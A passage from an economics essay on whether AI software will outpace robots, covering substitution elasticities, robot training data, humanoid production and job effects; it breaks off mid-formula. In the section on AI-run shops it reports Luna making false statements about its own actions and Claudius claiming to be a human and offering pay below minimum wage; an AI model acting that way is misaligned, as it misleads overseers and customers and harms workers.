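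Epoch AI also uses the elasticity of substitution between skilled and unskilled labour as a proxy. A review of 682 estimates from 72 studies found that most were between 1 and 3, but the true value may be nearer 4 because researchers seem more likely to publish low estimates. However, this proxy may overstate how easily software can replace manual workers, because a graduate can carry boxes when a warehouse is short of staff and a program cannot.

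Economists who expect slower growth use a different proxy, the elasticity between capital and labour. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, report estimates of 0.3 from a review of many studies, 0.4 to 0.5 from one recent paper and 0.5 to 0.7 from another. They argue that the elasticity between individual tasks must be lower, because a firm that gets more capital can also hand some of its workers' tasks to machines. They settle on 0.3. Kording and Marinescu use an estimate for capital and labour in manufacturing to describe how physical and intelligence work combine, which is also indirect evidence because labour includes both mental and manual work.

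Past spending on computers may be more informative. Jones and Tonetti note that a chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms would have shifted towards it as it got cheaper, and its share of income would have grown. The share rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s, but has since fallen to 3.0 percent, as we would expect if σ were below 1. One weakness of the comparison is that those computers couldn't do most mental work on their own, whereas the programs of 2026 increasingly can.

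Epoch AI takes an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 as a pessimistic lower limit, based on how people choose between food and other goods, and finds that American output would still double. This exceeds the ceiling of 1.52 times current output for a 34 percent share because Epoch AI assumes that half of the people who lose remote jobs take up manual ones. If all workers count equally, the move adds about a quarter to the number of manual workers and raises the ceiling to about 1.9. With Epoch AI's preferred elasticity of 10, output grows more than tenfold once there are 100 to 1,000 times as many remote workers, most of them programs.

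No study has directly measured σ between thinking and manual work. For small changes it could well be above 1, since a firm can often save some labour by planning better. For a thousandfold increase in thinking, a value below 1 seems more likely, because firms would run out of easy ways to replace manual work with planning and would still need people for tasks such as laying bricks.

### Moravec's paradox in Restrepo's model

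Moravec's paradox suggests that C will grow long before P does, but doesn't specify how long before. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) estimates the timing. It builds on a model by the economist Pascual Restrepo, in which AI can do any human task given enough computing power. Each task has a computing requirement, the number of operations needed to replace an hour of human work. In the model, as computing power grows, machines take over all the work that would otherwise hold back the economy. Wages settle at the cost of the computing that could replace the worker, and the labour share approaches zero.

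Bara changes the model so that physical tasks require far more computing than cognitive ones. In the numerical example, an hour of cognitive work takes 10^14 operations and an hour of physical work takes 10^21, ten million times as many. The economy has a billion hours of human labour a year. Its computing capacity starts at 10^22 operations a year and grows by about 22 percent annually.

Replacing a billion hours of cognitive work takes 10^14 × 10^9 = 10^23 operations a year, ten times the starting amount, which the economy reaches after about 11.5 years. Replacing a billion hours of physical work takes 10^30 operations a year, which it reaches after about 92 years. In the example, the two kinds of work have equal weight and σ is 1, so the labour share falls from 100 percent to 50 percent when machines take over cognitive work, and to zero when they take over physical work.

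The dates depend on inconsistent inputs. Bara's introduction puts the world's AI computing capacity at 10^22 FLOPS, which normally means operations per second, but the example uses 10^22 operations per year. If the figure is per second, the yearly capacity is about 32 million times larger, and the economy has more than enough computing for the cognitive work on the first day and enough for the physical work after about six years. The example also errs in the other direction, because a billion hours is a year's work for only half a million people. A workforce a thousand times larger would make both of the original dates about 35 years later.

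The 80-year gap between the dates comes entirely from the ten-million-fold difference in computing costs and the growth rate of computing. If computing doubled every year, the gap would shrink to 23 years. The example shows how a long period of scarce manual labour could arise, but the 92 years is not a reliable forecast.

A more basic problem is that the equation contains no robots. It treats a plumber's work as something that enough computing power alone can replace. The history of robotics gives little support for this, since Moravec's lizard-level robots did not appear even after ordinary laptops had more than enough computing power for them by his original estimate.

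A machine needs both computing and a body to do physical work, and whichever is scarcer limits how much work machines can do. Bara partly allows for this by letting some physical tasks require infinite computing, in which case people keep half of all income forever. But this overcorrects by treating the shortage of robot bodies as permanent, when factories can build more.

Other models have the same gap. *GATE* (2025), a growth model from Epoch AI, also uses the amount of computing power to calculate what share of tasks machines can do. Its introduction lists the difference between manual and cognitive tasks among the things the model does not capture.

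### Whether cheap thinking would make manual work more productive

All the ceilings in the table hold only if P stays at 1, but automating thinking would probably raise P. If a program schedules a building site so that electricians never wait for plasterers, the same electricians can install more wiring. A program that designs pipes to snap together saves plumbers hours on every job.

Kording and Marinescu accept that such gains exist but think they run out, an effect they call intelligence saturation. Roboticists use the word effector for anything that acts physically on the world, such as an arm or an excavator's shovel. Kording and Marinescu argue that intelligence makes an effector less wasteful, but that once no waste is left, more intelligence adds nothing, because the shovel can only move so much earth in an hour. Similarly, better control can help a car factory make more cars and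 scrap fewer parts until the machines reach their mechanical limits.

This argument is convincing for a *given* shovel, but engineers can also use intelligence to design a better one, or a different machine altogether. As Jones and Tonetti point out, a single combine harvester now replaces dozens of people who would once have threshed grain by hand. Specialised machines that people invented, none of them androids, have eliminated a great deal of manual work, and automated thinking might produce many more such machines.

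If σ is 0.5 in the two-input equation and a thousandfold increase in thinking also doubles what each manual worker can do, output rises to about 3.1 times its starting level instead of 1.54 times. But a single doubling raises the limit on output only once. When thinking is plentiful, output can grow no faster than P, so growth of 10 percent a year would require physical production to improve by about 10 percent every year.

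That would be extremely fast by past standards. Jones and Tonetti calculate how quickly output grew relative to the labour and capital that went into it. In American farming, where machines replaced manual labour on a huge scale, it grew by 3.3 percent a year between 1950 and 2021. The figure for all private business was 1.2 percent. Only the computer industry exceeded 10 percent, at 12.8. Earlier information technology also added less to growth than the progress in chips might suggest, at most one percentage point a year at its peak in the 1990s and 2000s, according to Kording and Marinescu.

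AI might beat those records by speeding up research. Epoch AI thinks its own estimates are too low because they leave out the new technology that many more minds would invent. How much faster research could go depends on whether it has bottlenecks of its own. A program can propose a thousand new battery materials in an afternoon, but someone has to make and test them. Mathematics doesn't require physical experiments, and AI has advanced very quickly there.

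*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) instead divides the economy's inputs into physical capital, which includes robots, chips and all other machines that act on the world, and instructions, which can come from people or AI. The two are complements, so unlimited instructions are of limited use to a fixed number of machines. But the number of machines can increase, so in this division growth depends on how quickly factories can add machines for AI to direct, rather than on the number of manual workers.

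### Weak links

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, uses the term "weak links" for the tasks that hold back the rest. The idea goes back to the economist Michael Kremer, who named his 1993 theory of economic development after the O-ring, a rubber seal. In 1986 an O-ring failed in the cold and destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, one of the most advanced machines in the world.

Jones and Tonetti model many tasks instead of two kinds of work, but they find the same limit on output when some of the tasks become infinitely productive. Software is about 2 percent of the American economy, so making all of it free and unlimited would raise output by only about 2 percent if σ were 0.5. If cognitive labour earns a third of national income, as they suppose, automating it completely would raise output by just 18 percent at their preferred σ of 0.3, but would more than triple it at a σ of 0.75.

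Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reports a similar calculation by Jones, in which replacing all cognitive labour adds 19 percent. This time cognitive labour makes up half of all inputs. A larger share should give a larger gain, and the ceiling formula gives 19 percent only if σ is 0.2. These small gains therefore depend heavily on σ, which nobody has measured well.

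Weak links can also be cognitive. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) gives the example of inverting a matrix, a standard calculation that computers do very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. If AI leaves some of this judgement to people, the two-input equation overstates the gains, because it is based on machines doing all cognitive work.

Jones and Tonetti also simulate growth over time. In their model, machines gradually take over tasks in production and research, new ideas make the machines better, and better machines take over more tasks. If machines keep improving at the rate they have across American business, annual growth rises only from 2 percent to 2.5 percent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than with constant growth. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 percent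 by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless there are essential tasks that only people can do.

The exact figures deserve little weight. The paper's front page carries the warning that "the numbers may change", and they already have, since the abstract of an earlier version put the gain by 2060 at 19 percent. Jones and Tonetti also estimated past automation by asking ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge how far machines had taken over each one in different years, a method they call "heroic measurement". They estimate that across American business, machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If ChatGPT's rate of automation were twice the true one, that minimum would fall to 0.1 points.

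Their result about the last few tasks is more robust. Suppose machines become infinitely good at 95 percent of tasks but can never do the other 5 percent. With σ at 0.3, output rises to about 3.6 times its starting level. Growth then slows to the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is half a percent a year. But when Hanson reserved a 5 percent share for people, he found that output would still double every 27 months indefinitely, because his equation sets σ at 1.

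Jones and Tonetti say that people seem likely to keep doing some tasks for at least several decades. Their examples include rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and helping a confused patient with dementia through the night. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) predicts that by about 2030 AI will outperform people at any of these tasks that growth requires, and that by 2040 the economy will be growing by at least 30 percent a year. Its main evidence is METR's measurements of how long a task AI can finish, which it expects to carry over to physical work. That is a large extrapolation, because METR's tasks are mostly in software and robots still fail at most household chores.

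But Bayesian Investor is right that σ matters much less once robots can do the remaining work. In the two-input equation, doubling both C and P doubles output whatever σ is. Energy or raw materials might then limit growth, as Bayesian Investor acknowledges, but human labour would not. Jones's slow growth and the blog's rapid growth are therefore compatible with the same σ. Bayesian Investor attributes almost all of the disagreement to when robots will be able to do general work as well as a typical person. Its own estimate is around 2030, and it interprets Jones's model as implying the 2040s or later.

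## How soon robots would follow human-level software

If capable robots followed human-level software within a few years, a shortage of manual labour would hold back the economy only briefly, and it would hardly matter which came first. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that robots would follow quickly, because software would do much of the work of developing them. It names control and cost as the main barriers to useful robots. Control, or getting a machine to move as flexibly as a person, depends on better algorithms and more computing power. Software that could do research would improve the algorithms, and costs usually fall as manufacturers build more.

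The paper calls the result an industrial explosion and describes a gradual start. At first there are no capable robots, so software designs them and manages the people who build them. Robots then replace those people. Eventually robots build more robots, along with the factories, power stations and chips they need, so the number of human workers no longer limits production. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast from the research group Forethought, Davidson and MacAskill add a later stage in which machines would build things molecule by molecule. That stage is much more speculative, and the case for androids doesn't depend on it.

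### Software that manages people

The first stage needs no robots, so companies can already try it. Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety start-up, began trying it on a very small scale in 2025. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a shop in the company's San Francisco lunchroom run by a version of Claude called Claudius. Claudius was good at finding suppliers, but employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a loss, and it once claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. After the first phase, Anthropic said it "would not hire Claudius" to run vending machines.

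In the second phase, Claudius ran on newer models and could see what it had paid for each item. Anthropic also made it check prices and delivery times before answering a customer, which was among the most useful changes. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared. But people still had to stock the shelves, deliver the goods and get Claudius out of bad deals. It was ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions in advance until an employee pointed out that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. It also tried to hire an employee as a security officer for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage.

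Andon Labs then tried programs that managed full-time staff. It signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco, gave a program called Luna $100,000 and told it to make a profit. Stan's *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026) reports that Luna chose the stock, set the prices and hired the staff. By August the shop had made sales but no profit. Luna had written an attendance policy and then lost track of it, and one worker arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna recommended dismissing the worker only after Andon Labs told it to look up the policy. OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026) adds that Luna made false statements about what it had done and tried to hire someone in Afghanistan.

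A café in Stockholm run by a program had similar results. According to Fortune (2026), the program advertised for a barista, read the applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made offers without help. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes how it also arranged electricity, internet and a permit for outdoor seating. But in its first month or so, the café took in $5,700 and spent more than $16,000, some of it on setting up. On some days the program ordered too much bread, and on others it ordered too late, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of 120 eggs that arrived at the café, which had no stove. The program suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven, but the staff explained that they would probably explode.

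These programs did well at jobs with a clear end, such as getting a permit, and badly at jobs that go on for months. Andon Labs blames the limited amount of text that the café's model can process at once. When an old order drops out of that text, the program has no record of it. This looks like the weakness behind GPT-5's score of zero for storing new memories. It would be a serious problem in a robot factory, where a manager must track thousands of parts, but developers could solve it in software without improving any robots. Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was no longer among the strongest models by the end of 2026.

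The baristas used their knowledge of ovens to correct their software manager's mistake about the eggs. A program that directs skilled people can rely on their physical knowledge, so it may not need much of its own at first.

Programs can also hire people for single errands. *RentAHuman*, a page on the website of the start-up investor Y Combinator, describes a marketplace where AI agents "coordinate and pay people to do real world work". The marketplace opened in February 2026 and reported 539,000 registered workers within two weeks. By July, more than 776,000 people had signed up, according to the platform's own count, cited in JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026).

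Signing up did not guarantee work. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) covers all 303 tasks that were publicly visible on 20 February. Together, the tasks had room for 12,049 workers, or about one place for every 45 people registered. The median pay was $25. Requesters had marked only 37 tasks as completed, and 35 of those had no record of anyone filling a place. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), a reporter tried to get work and earned nothing.

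About a third of the tasks came through channels meant for software. That doesn't prove that an AI decided to hire somebody, because a person can use the same channels. The count would also have missed programs working through an ordinary browser. Surprisingly, people could do 92 percent of the tasks remotely. Many were requests to follow an account on social media, which hardly tests whether software can get physical work done. The site does suggest that other parts of the process would be harder than finding willing people.

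### How robots learn and how much data they lack

Robots can replace people in physical jobs only if something can control the robots. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) argues that software able to do every remote job could also do this, because remote jobs such as mechanical engineering and animation require a good sense of space and of how objects move. Binder doesn't think robot bodies are the obstacle. People have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s, and surgeons operate through machines. Amputees have farmed and welded with a split hook, which is two rigid fingers on a cable with no sense of touch.

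The example of the prosthetic hook is a good reply to Brooks's argument about touch, but the person wearing the hook can feel the pull of the cable and has spent a lifetime handling things. A robot's software doesn't start with that experience and has to acquire it.

Most current models that control how robots handle objects start from a model already trained on images and text from the web, so it can connect the word "cup" with a picture of one. Engineers then train it on recordings of people steering robots through tasks. Each recording contains camera images, joint positions and the person's commands, usually with a short description of the task. The model predicts the next second or so of movement, and the engineers adjust it to bring the prediction closer to what the person did. In use, the robot makes the predicted movement and takes new images, and the model predicts again.

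Far less recorded data exists for training robots than text for training language models. Meta trained Llama 3, a 2024 language model, on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), or roughly 11 trillion words. A person reading 240 words a minute without a break would need about 780 million hours, or 89,000 years, to read them all. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, made a similar estimate in *Science Robotics* in 2025 and called the shortage of robot data a "100,000-year data gap".

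In 2024, Physical Intelligence trained its first general robot model on about 10,000 hours of recordings, or a little over a year. In November 2025 another start-up, Generalist AI, reported 270,000 hours, or about 31 years. That is 27 times as much, but a person would still need about 2,900 times as long to read the text used to train Llama 3.

The largest technology companies could afford the wages needed to close this gap. Paying people $30 an hour to steer robots for 780 million hours would cost about $23 billion. Recording all those hours in one year would take 195,000 robots, each running for 4,000 hours. That is far more humanoids than makers have built so far, but simple tabletop arms would be enough for many tasks.

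An hour of reading and an hour of robot practice are not really equivalent. Text from the web covers almost every subject, while a robot may learn very little about shirts from a thousand hours of folding the same towel. That is probably one reason today's robots so rarely transfer what they have learned to a new object or room. Recordings from many different kitchens would be more useful, but would cost more to collect.

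Simulation is a cheaper source of training data. Engineers can run thousands of virtual robots at once and vary the friction, weights and lighting so that what the robots learn also works in the real world. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* counts robotics among the fields where good simulations could often replace physical experiments. Simulation has worked well for walking, where the main contact is between a foot and the ground. It is harder to use for handling cloth, cables or food, because small errors in simulating how they bend or stick can ruin the movement that the robot learns.

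Video is even more plentiful, but it contains no motor commands and, as Brooks objects, no record of force. Physical Intelligence's robots managed the keys and the peanut butter without sensing force, but they had learned from demonstrations that included motor commands, so their success is weak evidence that ordinary video would be enough.

How long the gap would delay robots depends on how software reaches human level. If human-level software could learn as efficiently as a person, who doesn't need 89,000 years of practice to learn a trade, it would need only a few demonstrations and some time to practise, and Binder would be right that robots come almost automatically. Software that reached human level by training on more text and more problems with checkable answers might be very good at designing a simulator and still need millions of hours of practice to wire a socket. The models of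 2026 look more like the second kind.

### Gears, motors and factories

Suppose developers solve control. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) ask how many humanoids the world could build if they suddenly became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027. They compare what each robot needs with what suppliers make now.

Gearboxes would limit the production of humanoid robots before other parts did. A motor spins fast with little force, so each large joint needs a reducer, a gearbox that trades speed for force. Suppliers make about 3 million planetary reducers a year, and a fairly simple humanoid needs six, so production couldn't exceed about 500,000 humanoids a year even if nobody else bought these reducers. The supply of cycloidal reducers, another type, sets the same limit. Existing production of servo motors would be enough for about 4.5 million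 humanoids a year, and there are more than enough cameras and batteries. Many motors also need rare-earth magnets, which come mostly from China. In April 2025 Musk told investors that Chinese export controls on these magnets had affected production of Optimus.

Better hands would worsen the shortage of reducers. Tesla's current design has about 50 actuators, or powered joints, in each hand, and if other makers did the same, each robot might need three times as many reducers. But reducers are much easier to make than computer chips, because they need precision of micrometres rather than nanometres and don't require clean rooms. Denain and Rivière think production could increase 10 to 30 times by 2030 if demand surged.

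A company in a hurry can build a new factory in six to nine months in China, but in most Western countries it takes two years or more. Converting an existing American car plant takes six to ten months. Producing 10 million humanoids a year would require about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, 40,000 people to build them, and between 40,000 and 120,000 people to run them.

Denain and Rivière consider 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. They think more than 15 million would take unusual luck. They assume that ordinary engineers and managers run everything and that robots don't help, so production could exceed these figures with better software.

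Even 10 million robots a year would not end the shortage of manual labour. If each robot matched the mature android's 4,560 hours of human work a year, one year's production would do the work of about 23 million people, in a world with roughly 3.6 billion workers. People would still be doing nearly all manual work three years after robots became able to do most of it.

Flat sales of industrial robots are weak evidence that androids would be slow to follow human-level software. The consultancy Deloitte reports that sales have stayed at roughly 500,000 a year since 2021. As Binder explains, industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human ones for over half a century, but they could not see, and engineers had to program every movement at great expense. Sales were flat because few buyers had a use for such machines, and better control would make them useful to more buyers.

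### From 16,000 humanoids a year to 100 million

Carmakers build about 100 million vehicles a year, so this is a reasonable guess at what a mature humanoid industry might produce. Denain and Rivière estimate that makers built about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. The number of times production would have to double is:

log₂(100,000,000 ÷ 16,000) = log₂(6,250) ≈ 12.6

The starting figure makes little difference, far less than the doubling time does. Other counts for 2025 are as low as 13,000, which gives 12.9 doublings, while 18,000 would give 12.4.

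| Production doubles every | Growth per year | Time to reach 100 million | First full year above 100 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six months | 300% | 6.3 years | 2032 |
| Year | 100% | 12.6 years | 2038 |
| Two years | 41% | 25.2 years | 2051 |

Humanoid production has recently doubled about every six months, and shipments in the first half of 2026 kept up that pace. Denain and Rivière warn against extrapolating this trend, because production is still tiny and most buyers want the robots for research or publicity. If the trend continued, production would also reach the current limit on gears in early 2028.

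Few complicated products have grown so fast for long. Ford built about 10,700 Model Ts in 1909, close to the number of humanoids in 2025, and about 735,000 in 1917. Its output doubled every 16 months, but Ford was a very successful company. Total American car production grew from about 4,200 in 1900 to nearly 4.5 million in 1929, doubling roughly every three years. Smartphone sales rose from about 120 million in 2007 to a billion in 2013, doubling every two years, but phone makers already had factories and suppliers.

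Production has grown faster in wartime. According to Denain and Rivière, American production of fighter planes grew 2.8-fold a year during the Second World War, doubling every eight months. Tank production grew almost 4.5-fold a year, slightly faster than the rate in the first row of the table. To achieve this growth, the government took over much of the car industry, and production fell as soon as it was no longer needed for the war. To match the first row, humanoid makers would have to grow nearly as fast as tank production did, for more than six years.

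A mixed path seems more likely. If production reached 5 to 10 million robots a year at the end of 2030, as in Denain and Rivière's plausible case, it would have to double another 3.3 to 4.3 times to reach 100 million a year. If it doubled every year, it would get there in 2034 or 2035, about seven years after robots became capable. If it doubled only every two years, it would get there between about 2037 and 2039.

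### When robots build robots

Once robots can do the work in the factories that make them, growth could speed up instead of slowing as the industry matures. In the past, extra machines were of limited use without people to run them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that this limit would disappear and that industrial output could then double "every few years or even months".

The slower rate comes from how long factories take to build. Suppose a set of automated factories could build an equal number of new ones in two years. If they used three quarters of their capacity for this and the rest for other goods, their number would grow 1.75-fold every two years, or double about every two and a half years.

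The faster rate comes from how soon a robot would pay for itself. The paper assumes a $100,000 robot that works almost around the clock and so replaces about five people who each earn $50,000 a year. It would earn $250,000 a year and cost perhaps $25,000 to run, so it would recover its price in just over five months. If the owner spent all the earnings on more robots, the number of robots would double in that time, provided somebody could build them.

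This calculation assumes the robot is as fast and reliable as a person. The early android from the cost comparison would replace $28,800 of labour a year and cost $35,000 to run, so it would never pay for itself. The mature one would pay for itself in about eight weeks. Whether an explosion happens therefore depends mostly on how well the robots work and much less on their price.

The price of robots would probably fall anyway. The paper estimates that each robot would cost 97.5 percent less by the time the world built a billion a year, if robots followed Wright's law at the same rate as solar panels, with costs falling 20 percent for each doubling of cumulative production. At the 12 percent rate that Unitree's prices suggest, the drop would be 88 percent.

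Binder's method is more thorough. He uses US government tables from 2017 that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others and what equipment it owns. Steelmakers, for instance, need ore, electricity and furnaces, and furnace makers need steel. In his model, he replaces the human workers with robots and chips, which other industries in the tables have to produce. He then uses a method from the mathematician John von Neumann to calculate the fastest the whole system could grow if it reinvested everything.

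He estimates that physical output would double about once a year, or in well under two years allowing for construction time. Making robots and chips ten times as expensive hardly changes the result, because they are a small part of the total. If people consumed half of the output, it would still double every 20 months. *The industrial explosion*, from Forethought, also gives a doubling time of about a year, assuming current physical technology and fully automated mental work.

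Forethought's essay *The industrial explosion* goes further and suggests that tiny machines might eventually copy themselves in days or weeks. It argues partly by analogy with living things. A population of fruit flies, which have brains, limbs and digestion, can double its total weight in less than a week. But flies eat food that other organisms have already made, whereas robots would need mines and smelters. One reader replied that there is no reason to treat biology as an upper limit, since evolution may not have found the fastest design. The reader may be right, but the reply doesn't explain how to produce things faster than a car factory does.

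Some tasks might resist automation even then. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in twenty, workers could move from the other nineteen, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. With the same 5 percent of tasks and σ at 0.3, the two-input equation limits growth to 3.6-fold, because it keeps human work on those tasks fixed. Binder's figure is more realistic where the remaining tasks are easy to learn, such as clearing a jammed machine. It is too high if they need years of training or if the people who lose their jobs live elsewhere.

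A yearly doubling also applies to an economy that is already automated. In Binder's simpler model of the transition, which starts from today's factories, electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again. Robot production rises from almost nothing to tens of millions a year within a few years, which is more than Denain and Rivière expect by 2030, but not far more. In the meantime, robot makers would compete with everyone else for machine tools and construction workers, and physical goods would get more expensive before they got cheaper.

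Governments could slow this by refusing permits. Binder doubts they could stop it, because a country that allowed automated factories would soon be much richer than its neighbours. That is plausible over decades, but in the first few years a two-year wait to connect a factory to the grid would matter as much as the supply of gears.

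## Whose work and income change first in each case

Tyler thought a search company would probably build the first human-level AI, but he expected manual workers to lose their jobs first. In an undated video about whether machines will make people redundant, he said that many factory, warehouse, retail, cleaning and farm jobs did not seem far beyond what machines could do. He expected driving, clerical work, telephone work and personal assistance to come next. He thought displaced people would find other work at first, but eventually machines would take over jobs faster than people could find new ones.

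That order makes sense if capable robots come first, but software has mostly reversed it. Programs already write code and answer customers' questions, while robots still fail at most household chores. Driverless taxis mean that driving, too, is being automated before cleaning. Many repetitive and unpleasant jobs depend on seeing and handling things, so Moravec's paradox is a reason to doubt Tyler's assumption that machines would start with those jobs and free people for "higher" tasks.

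### What industrial robots did to jobs and wages

The best evidence about machines with bodies comes from industrial robots, which can be programmed for tasks such as welding, painting and packing. In *Robots and Jobs*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020) compared American commuting zones, areas where most people both live and work, from 1990 to 2007. They had national robot counts by industry but no local counts, so they estimated each zone's exposure to robots. For each industry, they multiplied the national increase in robots per thousand workers by the industry's share of local jobs, then added up the results. If carmakers added 20 robots per thousand workers, a town where a quarter of the workers made cars would get an exposure of five from that industry.

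Manufacturers might buy robots because they are already in trouble, and job losses with another cause would then be blamed on the robots. To reduce this risk, Acemoglu and Restrepo used the spread of robots through the same industries in Europe. European carmakers may buy robots because robots have improved, but not because American carmakers are struggling. The method would still fail if the same trouble hit both continents at once. However, the effects remained after accounting for Chinese imports, and the areas most exposed to robots had not been following different trends before 1990.

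One more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 percent. That is about 3.3 jobs lost nationally for each robot, according to Robohub's *how many jobs do robots really replace*. This number depends on how many jobs cheaper goods create in other places. In the 2017 version of *Robots and Jobs*, Acemoglu and Restrepo preferred an estimate of 5.6 jobs, but their estimate was 3 when they counted losses only in the industries that used the most robots.

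Assembly workers and others in routine manual jobs lost the most, especially those without a college education, and men lost somewhat more than women. Acemoglu and Restrepo found no offsetting gains in any occupation or at any level of education. They could not rule out that other new technology installed in factories at the same time caused part of the losses.

Androids could do more harm to manual workers than these figures suggest. A welder replaced by an industrial arm can still look for work in a warehouse or a cleaning company, but an android could do those jobs too. A fully human-level android would also threaten office workers, because its maker could copy its software onto servers. The American study is therefore a better guide to the effects of robots that can do only manual work than to those of human-level androids.

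### What software has done to young office workers

For software, the best-known evidence comes from the payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million American employees a month until June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups, using GPT-4's ratings of how much of each job a language model could take on. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment of young people in the exposed jobs is about 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other groups (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81).

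Experienced workers in the same occupations show no such gap, and employment across the whole sample grew by 6 percent. Employers mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing more of them. Base pay hardly changed, although the data leave out bonuses and shares. The losses were largest in occupations where people use Anthropic's Claude to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where people use it mainly for help with their own work. One possible explanation is that programs can replace what graduates learn from books more easily than what older colleagues learned on the job.

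Critics have offered other explanations. Exposed jobs tend to need a degree, and the pandemic may have left graduates less well prepared. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap between the most and least exposed groups shrank from 18 percentage points to 9. Exposed occupations had also boomed during the pandemic. Their relative position has fallen by about 30 points since mid-2020, but 13 of those points only reversed the boom. A national survey for 2022 to 2024 found a gap of 2 points, which could be due to chance, compared with 13 points in the payroll data.

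Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening for more than three years after the boom had unwound, which a simple return to normal would not explain. But they acknowledge that their findings are descriptive and do not prove that AI was the cause.

*AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026), a study of the code-suggestion program GitHub Copilot, comes much closer to showing cause. It examines 5,414 companies that already stored their code with GitHub. Large companies find it easiest to buy new software at a scheduled contract review, and these companies had set their review dates before Copilot existed. The timing of a review should therefore have been unrelated to how many programmers a company planned to hire.

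A year after their reviews, companies were 20 percentage points more likely to have adopted Copilot than those still waiting, and hired 7.6 percent fewer technical workers a month. The reviews changed the decision at only a minority of companies, so the effect on those companies must have been much larger. Raymond and Dillon estimate it at 29 percent, or about 39 hires a quarter instead of 55. Hiring of junior software engineers fell by roughly 40 percent, while hiring of experienced ones did not change. The companies did not dismiss more people, and 16 fewer hires a quarter makes little difference to an average workforce of 8,000.

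This is strong evidence, but only about one product at large companies between 2023 and mid-2025. The engineers those companies did not hire may have found work at smaller companies. Dillon works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub, so her employer has an interest in the result, although it isn't obvious which result it would prefer.

Raymond and Dillon's data also suggest that comparisons between occupations can exaggerate the effect of AI. Hiring slowed even at companies that never adopted Copilot, from 2.7 percent of staff a month at the start of 2022 to 1.8 percent at the end of 2024. They attribute at least half of the fall in technical hiring since 2022 to a general slump in those occupations. A researcher who compares programmers with, say, nurses could mistake the slump for an effect of AI.

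Research outside the United States also finds that companies are relying less on juniors, though not always that they employ fewer of them. *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* (Chandar and Klein Teeselink, 2026) used 154 million employment records from 41 countries and found that the junior share of staff fell at companies that adopted AI, mainly because they hired more senior people. In France, *Generative AI* (Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI, but companies that used AI heavily had about the same total employment as others.

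National evidence on AI and unemployment is mixed. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026) reports that American unemployment has risen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022. Workers in those occupations take longer to find new jobs, but they are not losing jobs faster than others. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant rise in graduate unemployment in the summer of 2026, even after counting graduates who wanted a job but were not looking for one. The Yale Budget Lab found no clear link between AI use and employment in October, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), by Federal Reserve staff, describes the effects on the labour market as "small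 and somewhat mixed".

Even economists' research assistants, who clean data and write code, have not disappeared. Wallsten (2026) used AI to read the acknowledgments of 11,718 economics papers for *Is AI Replacing Human Research Assistants?*. The share crediting an assistant fell from 40 percent before ChatGPT to 37 percent afterwards. Papers come out long after the research is done, so the newest models may have had a larger effect than this decline suggests.

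These results are compatible because national surveys reach few people of any one age in any one occupation, so they could easily miss a fall in hiring at large companies. It is fairly clear that software has reduced hiring of junior programmers at such companies, but much less clear that the same is happening across office work.

Robots can also slow hiring. Raymond and Dillon cite research showing that when German factories bought robots, the harm fell on young people starting work, while automation in the Netherlands displaced existing workers. A country's employment laws may therefore matter as much as the kind of machine.

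### Why manual wages could rise, and what could stop them

If software makes thinking plentiful while robots are still scarce, employers will have to compete for manual workers, whose wages should rise. The two-input equation for growth gives a rough idea of the effect. If employers pay manual workers what one more hour of their work adds to output, then:

Manual wage = (1 − a) × (Y ÷ P)^(1/σ)

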